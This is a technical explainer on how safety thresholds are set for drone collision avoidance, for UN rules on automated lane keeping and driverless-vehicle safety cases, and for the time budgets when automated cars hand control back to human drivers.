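The government research panel that later defined well clear for small drones first worked on large ones. Its candidates combined distance with time, since a fast aircraft is dangerous from further away. The obvious measure of time is the range divided by the closing speed, but it breaks down when two aircraft fly almost side by side. They may be 1,000 feet apart and closing so slowly that the calculated time is several minutes, yet one turn could bring them together in seconds. The panel therefore borrowed a measure called modified tau from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells the pilots of crewed aircraft to climb or descend when a collision threatens:

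τ = (r² − D²) / (r × c)

Here r is the horizontal range, c is the closing speed and D is a fixed distance. Once the range falls below D, the time counts as zero no matter how slowly the aircraft are closing.

Johnson, Mueller and Santiago (2015), in *Characteristics of a Well Clear Definition and Alerting Criteria*, used a NASA simulation of US airspace to test three candidate definitions of "well clear". The simulation combined about 18,000 drone flights a day, on missions such as cargo transport and fire monitoring, with crewed traffic reconstructed from radar recordings of 24 days in 2012. Again, no aircraft took avoiding action, and 270 near mid-air collisions occurred.

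| Time, horizontal distance, vertical distance | Losses of well clear | Share that became near mid-air collisions | Chance of a TCAS advisory before the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s, 6,000 ft, 475 ft | 18,139 | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| 35 s, 4,000 ft, 700 ft | 16,867 | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| 35 s, 4,000 ft, 450 ft | 11,938 | 2.2% | 8.6% |

The 475-foot candidate also covered aircraft that would reach the same height within 20 seconds. The panel had tuned this candidate and the 700-foot one to a risk of 1.5% on the Lincoln Laboratory encounter model, and NASA's separately built simulation gave almost the same figure, which supports the estimate. But a wide, flat boundary and a narrower, taller one can carry the same risk, so the panel needed other grounds for choosing.

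Under the candidate that became the standard for large drones, a drone loses well clear when modified tau is at most 35 seconds, the projected horizontal miss distance is at most 4,000 feet and the current height difference is at most 450 feet, all at the same moment. For two aircraft on a direct collision course, the horizontal boundary is about 18,600 feet at a closing speed of 300 knots and about 5,700 feet at 50 knots.

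### Why 700 feet became 450

The adopted definition is the 700-foot candidate with a lower vertical figure. Lowering that figure removed 4,929 encounters from the count, none of which had ended in a near collision. All three definitions cover the same 270 near collisions, so the risk of a near collision inside the boundary rose from 1.6% to 2.2% only because the boundary excluded harmless encounters. The drawback of the lower figure is that an aircraft descending towards the drone gets 250 feet closer before it counts as a problem.

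The most likely reason for the change is a rule that lets air traffic controllers treat 500 feet of vertical separation as enough between an aircraft flying by visual rules and one flying by instruments. Under a 700-foot definition, a drone could lose well clear while flying where a controller had put it. Johnson and colleagues present the 450-foot definition as the one that fits below 500 feet.

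However, TCAS at most of the relevant altitudes responds to aircraft that will pass within 600 feet vertically. Weibel and colleagues had warned in 2011 that any vertical distance below 600 feet would lead to many TCAS alerts. No single distance can therefore meet both requirements, because it would have to be less than 500 feet for the controllers and at least 600 for TCAS. Hardy, Jack and Hoffler, in *Sensitivity Analysis of Detect and Avoid Well Clear Parameter Variations*, state both aims, a boundary large enough to avoid TCAS advisories but not so large that it interferes with air traffic control.

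Simulation showed the trade-offs of each option, and people then had to choose one. *Ensuring Interoperability between UAS Detect-and-Avoid and Manned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (Thipphavong, Cone and Lee, 2017) describes a recommendation to the FAA and to a committee of RTCA, a US body that writes aviation standards, followed by comments from both and then a consensus. The choice favoured the controllers and accepted roughly nine times the chance of an early TCAS advisory. This was acceptable because, according to *Low C-SWaP Detect and Avoid* (Serres, 2019), the panel required a risk below 5%, and 2.2% was well under that limit. The negotiators also kept the old figure for an advisory alert. In the version that K&L Gates' *Safe Separation* describes, this alert comes at 700 feet, alongside the 450-foot standard.

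### Alerts around the boundary

A remote pilot needs some warning before the drone reaches the boundary. *SC-228 Inclusion of DAA Warning Alert for TCAS Interoperability* (Fern, 2016) describes the alerts that NASA tested with the new definition. A preventive alert marks an aircraft that is not on course to cross the boundary but is within 700 feet vertically, so a small change of path could make it a threat. A corrective alert means that the software predicts a loss of well clear within 75 seconds, and a warning alert means that it predicts one within 25 seconds.

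These times are measured to the loss of well clear, not to a collision. In the 300-knot head-on case, the aircraft cross that boundary about 37 seconds before their closest approach, so the warning comes about a minute before they would meet. NASA supported the separate warning with experiments in which remote pilots reacted to it quickly. The RTCA standard set the minimum average notice for a warning at 25 seconds.

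To measure the drawbacks of earlier alerts, Johnson and colleagues varied the modified tau, height difference and horizontal distances that set off an alert, and counted how many alerts came before an actual loss of well clear. The four settings below all kept the horizontal distances at 4,000 feet.

| Alert threshold | Alerts in 24 days | Share followed by a loss of well clear |
|---|---|---|
| 90 s, 450 ft | 21,319 | 55.9% |
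| 70 s, 700 ft | 23,712 | 50.3% |
| 90 s, 700 ft | 29,230 | 40.8% |
| 110 s, 700 ft | 35,754 | 33.3% |

At 110 seconds, two-thirds of alerts were needless escalations. Johnson and colleagues worried that pilots who get many such alerts would learn to ignore them. Earlier alerts also require sensors with longer range. To cover 99% of alerts, the drone must detect aircraft 7 nautical miles ahead at 70 seconds and 12 nautical miles ahead at 110 seconds.

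Many of the 450-foot alerts came too late, although the table makes that threshold look the most efficient. In theory, an alert at 90 seconds gives 55 seconds' notice of a 35-second boundary. Half of the 450-foot alerts gave 17 seconds or less, because other aircraft turned, climbed or descended into conflict at short range. A height threshold of 700 feet, which had been awkward as a limit, worked well for the alert. With the boundary still at 450 feet, it increased both the median and the mean notice to more than 25 seconds.

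Another threshold keeps the drone's guidance from conflicting with TCAS. If TCAS advises the crewed aircraft to climb while the drone's software also suggests a climb, the two maneuvers may cause a collision. Thipphavong and colleagues therefore looked for a zone in which the software stops offering vertical guidance. The drone had to enter this zone before any TCAS advisory was issued, in every possible encounter. Sampling typical traffic would test this rule poorly, so they combined every chosen value of speed, heading, climb rate and offset into 1.3 million encounters, including very rare ones.

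The accepted version of the zone begins when the closest approach is less than 50 seconds away and the aircraft are either less than 50 seconds from the same height or less than 800 feet apart vertically. The first draft required both vertical conditions and left part of TCAS's alerting region uncovered.

### Risk ratios and the small-drone standard

When testers calculate the risk ratio of an avoidance system, they also count the collisions that the system itself causes:

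risk ratio = (collisions the system failed to prevent + collisions it caused) / collisions without the system

The second term matters because a drone that turns away from a harmless position can turn into an aircraft's path.

The rate of near mid-air collisions with an avoidance system is its risk ratio multiplied by the rate without the system. In the NASA simulation, large drones had about one near mid-air collision per 2,300 flight hours when nobody took avoiding action. A system with a risk ratio of 0.10 would reduce this to about one per 23,000 hours. In busier airspace, the system would have more near collisions even with the same ratio.

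The risk-ratio limits of 0.18 and 0.30 come from the 2023 edition of ASTM F3442, the main standard for small drones. The looser limit applies to aircraft that do not broadcast their position, presumably because they are hard to find with the drone's own sensors alone. ASTM replaced that edition with F3442-25 in May 2025, so designers should take the limits from the new text rather than older summaries. The 2023 scope covered drones up to 25 feet across that fly slower than 100 knots. The current scope refers to "smaller unmanned aircraft" that meet crewed ones in airspace of low or medium risk.

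The numbers may change again. ASTM's *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* proposes to refine the risk ratios using newer research, including work on how well pilots see other aircraft and how well others see them. It would also add guidance on "new probabilistic definitions" of losing well clear. In 2011, Weibel and colleagues raised the similar possibility that a drone could avoid any position where the collision risk is too high, instead of keeping a fixed distance.

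### Two ways to dodge an aircraft

In November 2026, Amazon's drone-delivery business published *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026), which shows how much a risk ratio depends on what goes into it. The study simulated the MK30 delivery drone in 10,000 encounters with helicopters, fixed-wing aircraft, ultralights and hot-air balloons. The drone detects other aircraft at less than a kilometre, so it has at most about 20 seconds to act. When it recognises a threat, it moves up to 30 metres off its route, flies parallel to it and then returns. The study compares two policies for choosing which way to move.

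One policy steers directly away from the point where the software expects the other aircraft to pass. A second policy allows for errors in that prediction by steering at right angles to the plane that contains both flight directions. The other aircraft's true position at the closest approach probably lies in this plane, because a camera measures direction well but distance badly. If a helicopter crosses the drone's route in level flight, the plane is horizontal, so the drone climbs or descends.

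Without any manoeuvre, 980 of the 10,000 encounters ended in a collision. Steering away from the expected point left 81 collisions, a risk ratio of 8.27%, and steering away from the plane left 34, or 3.47%. Much of the difference came from collisions that the manoeuvre caused in encounters that would otherwise have ended safely. Steering away from the expected point caused 48 of these, and steering away from the plane caused 9.

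| Other aircraft | Collisions with no manoeuvre | Risk ratio, away from the point | Risk ratio, away from the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloons | 566 | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Fixed-wing | 118 | 18.64% | 10.17% |
| Helicopters | 234 | 16.24% | 6.84% |
| Ultralights | 62 | 32.26% | 8.06% |
| All | 980 | 8.27% | 3.47% |

Including balloons lowers the overall ratios. They made up 13% of the encounters but 58% of the collisions without a manoeuvre, and the drone avoided nearly all of them under either policy. Without balloons, the ratios rise to 19.3% and 8.0%. Callari and colleagues did not weight the aircraft types by how often a drone would meet them, and they advise using the separate figures for each type in airspace with a different mix of traffic. Some of those figures are uncertain. The 8.06% for ultralights is based on five collisions, and its 95% upper bound is 17%.

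Which policy is better also depends on how far the drone is allowed to move vertically. When the researchers allowed only 15 metres of vertical movement but kept 30 metres sideways, the ranking reversed, with 8.8% for steering away from the point and 12.7% for steering away from the plane. The second policy mostly climbs or descends, so it lost half of its usual movement. An operator who lowered the drone's ceiling after testing could therefore reverse the ranking without changing the software.

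These ratios can't be compared with the 0.30 in the ASTM standard. Amazon counted a collision when an aircraft other than a balloon came within 7 metres horizontally and 3.5 metres vertically of the drone. The standard counts near mid-air collisions, which extend to 152 metres horizontally and 30 metres vertically. A 30-metre dodge can prevent a collision and still leave a near mid-air collision, so using the standard's definition would give a much higher ratio. The dodge is also a last resort. An aircraft detected at one kilometre and closing at 150 knots reaches the 2,000-foot well-clear distance for small drones in about five seconds, which leaves the drone little time to maintain that distance.

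### Testing the assumptions behind the distances

Weibel and colleagues assumed in their 2011 risk map that neither aircraft would react. They reasoned that the boundary should mark the moment when a pilot would begin to manoeuvre, so nobody would have manoeuvred before it. They acknowledged that avoiding action would probably lower the risk but could create some new conflicts. Leaving it out matters when choosing between boundaries, because the map doesn't show which ones a drone can keep to.

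Later work filled this gap for medium-sized drones that meet aircraft without transponders. *Defining Well Clear Separation for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operating with Non-cooperative Aircraft*, by Chen, Gill and colleagues, compared four new candidate boundaries, with horizontal distances of 1,500 to 2,500 feet, with the existing 4,000-foot standard. Serres presented results from a million simulated encounters that included avoidance software and a model of the remote pilot. All five boundaries had risk ratios between 0.016 and 0.028, with no statistically significant difference. The choice of boundary, which had taken so much negotiation, barely affected the risk of collision once the drone took avoiding action.

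The radar for the 4,000-foot standard weighed more than 50 pounds, too much for many of these drones. When the simulated sensors had a range of only 2 nautical miles, the risk ratio rose sharply under the 4,000-foot standard but hardly changed under the three smallest candidates. Much of the 4,000-foot boundary's size was due to TCAS, which aircraft without transponders don't carry. For these encounters, the RTCA committee chose 2,200 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically and dropped the time condition. The simulations assumed sensors without measurement errors, and Serres listed sensor noise for future work.

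The early map also assumed that drones would fly like existing aircraft, because both aircraft in each pair came from the same model. Slow drones take longer to get out of the way. Hardy and colleagues simulated a drone that turned at 3 degrees per second and met an aircraft head-on at 170 knots. To stay outside the 35-second, 4,000-foot boundary, the drone had to begin its turn at least 3.4 nautical miles away, even at its most favourable speed of 59 knots. With a 1,500-foot boundary and no time condition, the shortest distance was 1.5 miles. Johnson and colleagues had already replaced ordinary flight plans with drone missions, including some in which drones loiter or fly in grids. Amazon used an exact model of the MK30's flight controller.

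Height is a harder problem because the 2011 encounters took place at 7,500 feet, far above where delivery drones fly. Callari and colleagues point out that patrol helicopters and paramotors, which fly lower, turn more often than cruising aircraft, so predictions that assume a straight path go wrong sooner. Amazon used models trained on traffic flying under visual flight rules for three of its aircraft types. It built its own model for balloons because the published one lacked the accelerations and turn rates that the simulator needed.

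The small-drone distance of 2,000 by 250 feet has had less of this scrutiny. ASSURE's *Validate sUAS Well Clear Requirements*, a project outline from an FAA-sponsored university alliance, notes that such distances often rest on simulations without avoidance maneuvers. When the project began, nobody had assessed the distances together with sensor range, the needs of remote pilots, right-of-way rules and the proposed risk ratios. Unifly took part in this project, and ASTM lists the project among the research it will consider when it revises the risk ratios.

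## Pass marks for self-driving cars from simulated human drivers

The risk ratio for drones compares an aircraft that has an avoidance system with one that takes no avoiding action. Regulators set a harder standard for self-driving cars, which must do at least as well as a good human driver. Nobody can put a real driver through thousands of near-crashes, so regulators simulate one. If the simulated driver avoids a crash, the self-driving car must avoid it too.

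UN Regulation No. 157 was the first international rule to base pass marks on simulated human drivers. It took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorway-like roads while a person stays ready to take over on request. The original text, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), allowed the systems only in passenger cars and only at speeds up to 60 km/h. The amended text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), raises the maximum to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself when it has to make a safe stop.

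The regulation's main compliance limit is that an active system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To apply it, an authority has to know how extreme a situation the manufacturer should have expected, and whether a good driver would have avoided a collision. The regulation gives detailed numbers for "preventable" but sets no frequency above which a situation counts as "foreseeable".

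### One cut-in, step by step

The regulation offers two driver models as guidance for three kinds of scenario. In a cut-in, a car from the next lane moves in front. In a cut-out, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary vehicle. In the third scenario, the car ahead brakes. Both simulated drivers can brake but can't steer.

The first is the competent and careful driver model, or careful-driver model for short. It handles a cut-in as follows:

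1. The other car may wander up to 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane without any reaction.
2. Once it goes further, the simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the car begins to slow.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop on a dry road.

The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. This is the gap divided by the closing speed.

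Suppose a lane-keeping car is travelling at 60 km/h, and a car travelling at 40 km/h in the next lane drifts towards it at 1 metre per second. The closing speed is 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second. If the gap is 12 metres when the other car passes the 0.375-metre mark, it shrinks by 6.4 metres before the simulated driver starts braking. It shrinks by another 3.6 metres while the driver slows to the other car's speed, which leaves 2 metres. A crash here therefore counts as preventable, and the automated car must avoid it.

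With a gap of 8 metres, only 1.6 metres remain when the simulated driver starts braking, and it hits the other car at a closing speed of about 18 km/h, so the crash counts as unpreventable under this model. The gap that separates preventable from unpreventable crashes at these speeds is almost exactly 10 metres.

An automated car can react faster than a person, and the regulation allows for that. It requires the system to avoid any collision that it can avoid safely without causing another, and it has a separate formula for cut-ins. The system must avoid the collision if

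time to collision > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

where v is the closing speed in metres per second and the times are in seconds. Braking at 6 m/s² from a closing speed of v takes a distance of v²/12, and dividing this by v turns it into a time. The 0.35 seconds allow for a delay before braking. The formula applies at the moment when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking, provided that the other car keeps a constant speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

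At a closing speed of 5.6 metres per second, the threshold is 0.81 seconds, which is a gap of 4.5 metres. If the tyre reaches that point 0.7 seconds after the car passes the 0.375-metre mark, the formula covers initial gaps above about 8.4 metres. Under the formula, the automated car must therefore avoid some crashes that the careful-driver model can't.

The second driver in the regulation, added by amendment, is the Fuzzy Safety Model. It is "fuzzy" because it rates danger on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of switching from safe to unsafe at one threshold. It first checks whether the two cars' paths conflict, by comparing how soon the other car will reach the simulated driver's path with how long the simulated driver needs to get completely past the other car. With ordinary cars in the example, the first time is about 1.6 seconds and the second about 3.5, so the paths conflict from the first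 sideways movement. The model then checks the gap, and at these speeds it treats anything under about 42 metres as less than fully safe. After a delay of 0.75 seconds, it brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 4 m/s² for a mild risk and up to 6 m/s² for a serious one.

The fuzzy driver doesn't wait for the other car to leave its usual zone, so it begins braking about 0.8 seconds before the careful-driver model. That is early enough to avoid the crash at 8 metres, even though the fuzzy driver brakes more gently.

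| Gap at the 0.375 m mark | Careful-driver model | Cut-in formula | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | Avoids the crash | Car must avoid it | Avoids the crash |
| 9 m | Crashes | Car must avoid it | Avoids the crash |
| 8 m | Crashes | No fixed duty | Avoids the crash |

An automated car that crashes at 8 metres could pass if the authority uses the careful-driver model and fail if it uses the fuzzy model. The regulation allows either choice, since it states that "guidance can be taken" from the two models.

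### How hard a braking car is foreseeable

Without a number for "foreseeable", a manufacturer and an authority may disagree about which scenarios the car has to handle at all. In 2023, two researchers at the Dutch research organisation TNO proposed a way to calculate it. de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, start from a tolerated frequency, such as 0.1 per hour, and look for a range of scenarios that a car will leave only that often:

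episodes per hour × share of episodes outside the range = tolerated frequency

The data came from 20 experienced drivers, who each drove a 50-kilometre route six times in a car with three radars and a camera. In 63 hours on urban roads, rural roads and highways, the car ahead slowed down 1,300 times, or 20.6 times an hour. To leave 0.1 of these episodes an hour outside the range, the bound must exclude about 1 in 206.

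The researchers used two methods to estimate how often hard braking occurs. One, kernel density estimation, places a small bell curve on each recorded episode and adds the curves. The combined curve follows the recorded episodes closely and extends a little beyond the hardest braking in the data.

The alternative, extreme value theory, uses only the far end of the data. The researchers kept the hardest tenth of the episodes, in which average braking exceeded 1.18 m/s², and fitted a curve that theory predicts for the extremes of a wide class of distributions:

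P(excess > z) = (1 + γz/β)^(−1/γ)

Here z is the amount by which braking exceeds 1.18 m/s². The fitted values were 0.051 for γ, which controls how slowly the tail thins out, and 0.36 m/s² for β, which sets the tail's scale. Braking in the hardest tenth occurs about 2.06 times an hour, so a tolerated frequency of 0.1 per hour corresponds to a probability of about 0.048. The formula then gives an excess of almost 1.2 m/s² and a bound of 2.34 m/s².

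| Tolerated frequency of harder braking | Kernel density bound | Extreme value bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per hour (once in 10 hours) | 3.01 m/s² | 2.34 m/s² |
| 0.01 per hour (once in 100 hours) | 5.41 m/s² | 3.36 m/s² |

A car braking from 100 km/h needs about 165 metres to stop at an average deceleration of 2.34 m/s², but 71 metres at 5.41 m/s². An automated car that can cope with the car ahead braking at up to 3.2 m/s² would meet both bounds for 0.1 per hour but neither for 0.01 per hour.

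The two columns are not exactly comparable, because the kernel range limits both braking and the speed of the car ahead, which share the tolerated frequency, while the extreme value bound limits braking alone. But the gap between the methods widens from 29% to 61% as the tolerated frequency falls, mainly because so little data remains. 63 hours of driving should contain about six episodes beyond a bound of 0.1 per hour, but only 0.6 beyond a bound of 0.01 per hour. The lower row therefore depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve. De Gelder and Op den Camp acknowledge that convenience was their only reason for choosing the bell-shaped kernel.

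As a rough guide, they recommend at least as many hours of data as one divided by the tolerated frequency, which means 100 hours for 0.01 events per hour. Even that is not much data, because an event that occurs at that rate would be absent from 100 hours of recordings 37% of the time. For a large fleet they suggest a much lower tolerated frequency, and one event per million hours would require about a million hours of recordings. The recordings must also match the operational design domain. The ones used here came from one route in daylight and good weather, so they can't support a bound for night driving or rain.

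Larger datasets can have gaps too. In *The ConScenD Dataset*, Tenbrock, König and colleagues (2021) extracted more than 340 scenarios that match the regulation from drone footage of about 110,000 vehicles on German motorways. Most involved speeds above the 60 km/h limit then in force, and no leading car braked to a standstill, a case the regulation mentions. The regulation left the choice of test values to the manufacturer and the technical service, the organisation that tests the car for the authority.

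### Which driver to simulate

De Gelder and Op den Camp simulated a driver with an average reaction time of 0.92 seconds and maximum braking of 6 m/s² to decide which crashes are preventable. They used importance sampling to capture rare crashes, and estimated that this driver would crash in 1 of every 1,280 episodes in which a leading car slows and 1 of every 485 cut-ins.

At 20.6 slowing cars and 4.7 cut-ins an hour, those rates mean the simulated driver would crash about once every 39 hours. Experienced drivers usually go years without a crash, so the simulated driver is too weak, the sampled scenarios are too severe, or both. An automated car that only matched this benchmark would be far too dangerous to approve. The researchers meant the calculation as a proof of concept, and they say real approvals would need evidence that the driver model is realistic.

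They also describe a test for individual scenarios, in which a crash counts as preventable if the simulated driver avoids it more than half the time. For example, if the car ahead loses 85% of its speed at an average of 5 m/s², the crash is preventable when that car starts at 20 m/s, but not at 30 m/s. Judging each scenario separately is stricter than comparing average crash rates, because a self-driving car with a good average may still crash where a person would not. But it could delay the deployment of cars that would make traffic safer overall.

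In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) ran several reference drivers through the same scenarios. They took 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs and 482 episodes of hard braking from the German drone footage. None had ended in a crash, so they replayed each one ten times with the gap to the following car ranging from 2 seconds down to 0.2 seconds. Besides the two drivers from Regulation 157, they tested one built from the regulation's cut-in formula and one that follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of rules for safe distances.

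| Reference driver | Crashes in 3,620 cut-in runs | Crashes in 8,190 cut-out runs | Crashes in 4,820 braking runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in formula | 349 (9.6%) | 195 (2.4%) | 2,202 (45.7%) |
| Careful-driver model | 538 (14.9%) | 65 (0.8%) | 1,303 (27.0%) |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 266 (7.3%) | 21 (0.3%) | 6 (0.1%) |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 387 (10.7%) | 23 (0.3%) | 15 (0.3%) |

The automated car may crash in any run where the reference driver crashes. In the braking runs, this would allow 1,303 crashes if the reference is the careful-driver model, but only 15 if it is the fuzzy model. The choice of reference driver therefore determines how strict the rule is, even though the legal wording stays the same.

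These runs amount to a stress test, since following 0.2 seconds behind another car at 100 km/h leaves a gap of under 6 metres. The percentages are therefore not crash rates for real traffic. The 2,202 crashes also make the regulation look more lenient than it is, because its formula applies only to cut-ins. A separate clause requires the system to stop behind a leading car that brakes fully, unless a cut-in has shortened the following distance. The formula and the careful-driver model do badly in the braking runs because they do not account for the leading car's deceleration and react only when the time to collision is short.

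Which simulated driver performs better depends on the scenario. In the worked example, the fuzzy driver avoided a crash that was excusable under the formula, but across all the cut-in runs the formula driver crashed less often. An authority therefore can't make the rule stricter in every scenario just by switching from one simulated driver to the other.

Even the description of the scenario affects the result. When de Gelder and Op den Camp replaced the recorded braking with the regulation's simplified version, the simulations missed many of the failures. They recommend requiring manufacturers to justify how they simplify scenarios.

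These counts don't show which model resembles a good driver. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tests this with 38 real near-crashes from a US study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each, a car had cut in and the driver had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed each event without the driver's braking and let each of the regulation's two models take over.

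The careful-driver model braked in 34 of the 38 cases, later than the human in 27 of them, with a median delay of 0.5 seconds. Without braking, 24 of the 38 cases would have ended in a crash, and the model failed to prevent 3 of those crashes. In all three, the other car moved sideways quickly. A person would probably have noticed the urgency, but the model responds 1.15 seconds after the other car crosses a fixed line, however fast that car is moving.

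The fuzzy model never crashed. It braked before the human in 28 of the 38 cases, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds, and in five cases it led by more than 2 seconds. Once it braked for a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues argue that a benchmark this cautious could label a crash preventable when even a careful person could not have avoided it, because the model had already slowed down for another car's harmless wobble.

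The sample is small and favours the human drivers in one respect, since a near-crash is by definition an event in which the driver avoided a crash. This bias is probably slight, because only 3 of the 685 events in the original selection were crashes. The drivers were also younger than average, and Olleja and colleagues think they were no better than typical drivers. If so, a "competent and careful" model should have reacted sooner than they did, which makes the careful-driver model's late braking harder to justify.

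Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares its software with its own reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), which is sober, alert and already watching the danger. This is a higher standard than the average motorist, whose record includes drunk and distracted driving. According to de Gelder and Op den Camp's 2023 paper, Waymo's researchers have also proposed combining comparisons in individual scenarios with a threshold for each scenario category, so that a serious weakness isn't missed because the average is good.

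### From pass marks to safety cases

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two broader rules, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The technical regulation also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States. Both cover systems that do all the driving, and Regulation 185 includes buses and lorries.

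Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that a system must still be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The difference is in how a manufacturer shows this. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the new rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the meeting record in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE).

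UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists manufacturers' main duties. A manufacturer must have an audited safety management system that covers the product's whole life. It must also test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and show that its virtual tools are credible. After launch, it must keep monitoring the vehicles and report how they perform.

For the cut-in at 9 metres, an authority applying Regulation 157 can put the speeds into a formula and see that the car must avoid the crash. Under a safety case, the manufacturer explains which cut-ins it considered, what it assumed a careful driver could do, and why the results are good enough. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records guidance proposed by the United Kingdom in May 2026 that would let a manufacturer compare its system with a reference driver or use an approach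 based on the system's behaviour.

One argument for the change is that nobody can write a formula for every situation. Regulation 157 covers only motorway-like roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, and it still includes a caveat that a system might not avoid every collision outside the conditions the regulation describes. A self-driving taxi in a city faces far more kinds of traffic conflict. A company can also put a better driver model in its safety case as soon as researchers develop one, whereas a flawed model in a regulation stays there until governments agree to amend it.

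In-service reporting also helps with the shortage of data on rare events. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day produce 10,000 hours of experience, compared with the 63 hours on which the braking bounds are based. A regulator could use those records to check whether the scenarios that a manufacturer called unforeseeable are as rare as it estimated. But the public is exposed to the cars while the data accumulate.

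The main argument against the change is that it makes results harder to compare. Two manufacturers could each demonstrate that their cars match a careful driver while using very different driver models, and the 2024 comparison shows how far apart such benchmarks can be. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to choose a lenient model. The authority then needs enough expertise to challenge the choice, and different authorities may reach different conclusions. De Gelder and Op den Camp wanted numbers for "foreseeable" and "preventable" because vague terms could lead to disputes between developers and authorities.

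The guidance that should narrow these differences isn't finished. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), governments may adopt it in March 2027, nine months after the rules. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) records that China's representative welcomed the technical regulation but described national rules with additional and more detailed provisions. This suggests that China, one of the largest car markets, wants more detail than the global text contains, though it isn't an objection to safety cases.

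An authority could combine the two approaches by accepting a safety case and also asking every manufacturer to run the same few reference drivers through the same set of scenarios. The results would show how strict each manufacturer's own benchmark is, even if the authority didn't use them as a pass mark.

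## Experiments on when a machine should call a person

A lane-keeping car approved under UN Regulation 157 hands control back to the driver when it reaches the limit of what it can do. This is safe only if the driver can take over in time. The same applies to a drone that alerts a remote pilot or a robot that messages a supervisor, so anyone setting an escalation threshold needs to know how long people take to respond.

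### The time budget

The time budget is the time between the call for help and the moment when it is too late to act. It has to cover the person's response and the manoeuvre that follows:

time budget ≥ noticing + deciding + acting + manoeuvre

Most people respond close to the typical time, but a few take much longer. In an invented example, drivers take 3 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and then need 4 seconds to steer around an obstacle. The response times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for data with a long right tail.

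| Share of drivers who respond in time | Response time allowed | Time budget needed |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | 3.0 s (the mean) | 7.0 s |
| 95% | 5.8 s | 9.8 s |
| 99% | 8.1 s | 12.1 s |
| 99.9% | 11.6 s | 15.6 s |

A designer who plans for the mean response time leaves 41% of drivers with too little time. To choose a better number, the designer must decide what share of responses can be late, which depends on what happens when nobody responds. Allowing more time means calling earlier, which causes more needless escalations.

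### Drivers who take back control

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request, or from the event that makes a takeover necessary, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had little reason to hurry.

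In direct comparisons, drivers holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 seconds longer to take over. Takeover times also varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was slower, so a margin that is adequate for attentive drivers may be too small for distracted ones. Real takeovers may be slower than these figures, because only five of the studies used real cars and drivers were a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. A driver who has not had a request for months may be slower than those in the experiments.

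Under Regulation 157, the car must wait at least ten seconds after asking an unresponsive driver to take over before it begins a safe stop, unless it has a severe fault. In the invented example, ten seconds would be enough for about 96% of drivers. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. On average, drivers in those experiments took 2.65 seconds to take over, and the recommended budgets left another 6 seconds, for a total of 8.65 seconds. Ten seconds is therefore a reasonable allowance for an awake driver, though not for every driver.

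The regulation can allow some drivers to respond late because the car will stop by itself, but the car needs enough road to wait for the driver and then stop. At 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres if it then brakes at 4 m/s², the usual maximum for a safe stop under the regulation. It must therefore call the driver at least 524 metres before a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, and handle sudden obstacles itself.

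Some cars give far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes tests of two real cars that drifted out of their lanes. On average, one asked the driver to take over 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Even the fastest group of drivers in Zhang and colleagues' results would, on average, have responded too late. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), a simulator study of sleeping drivers, allowed much more time. The car raised the driver's seat from a reclined position and allowed 30 seconds for the takeover before it stopped.

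Faster takeovers can be less safe. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds of warning but most safely with seven. Sekadakis and Yannis's meta-analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher braking and steering, more weaving and moderately more crashes. This may be partly because drivers respond fastest in the most dangerous situations. A designer who chose a threshold by reaction time alone could end up preferring late, alarming requests.

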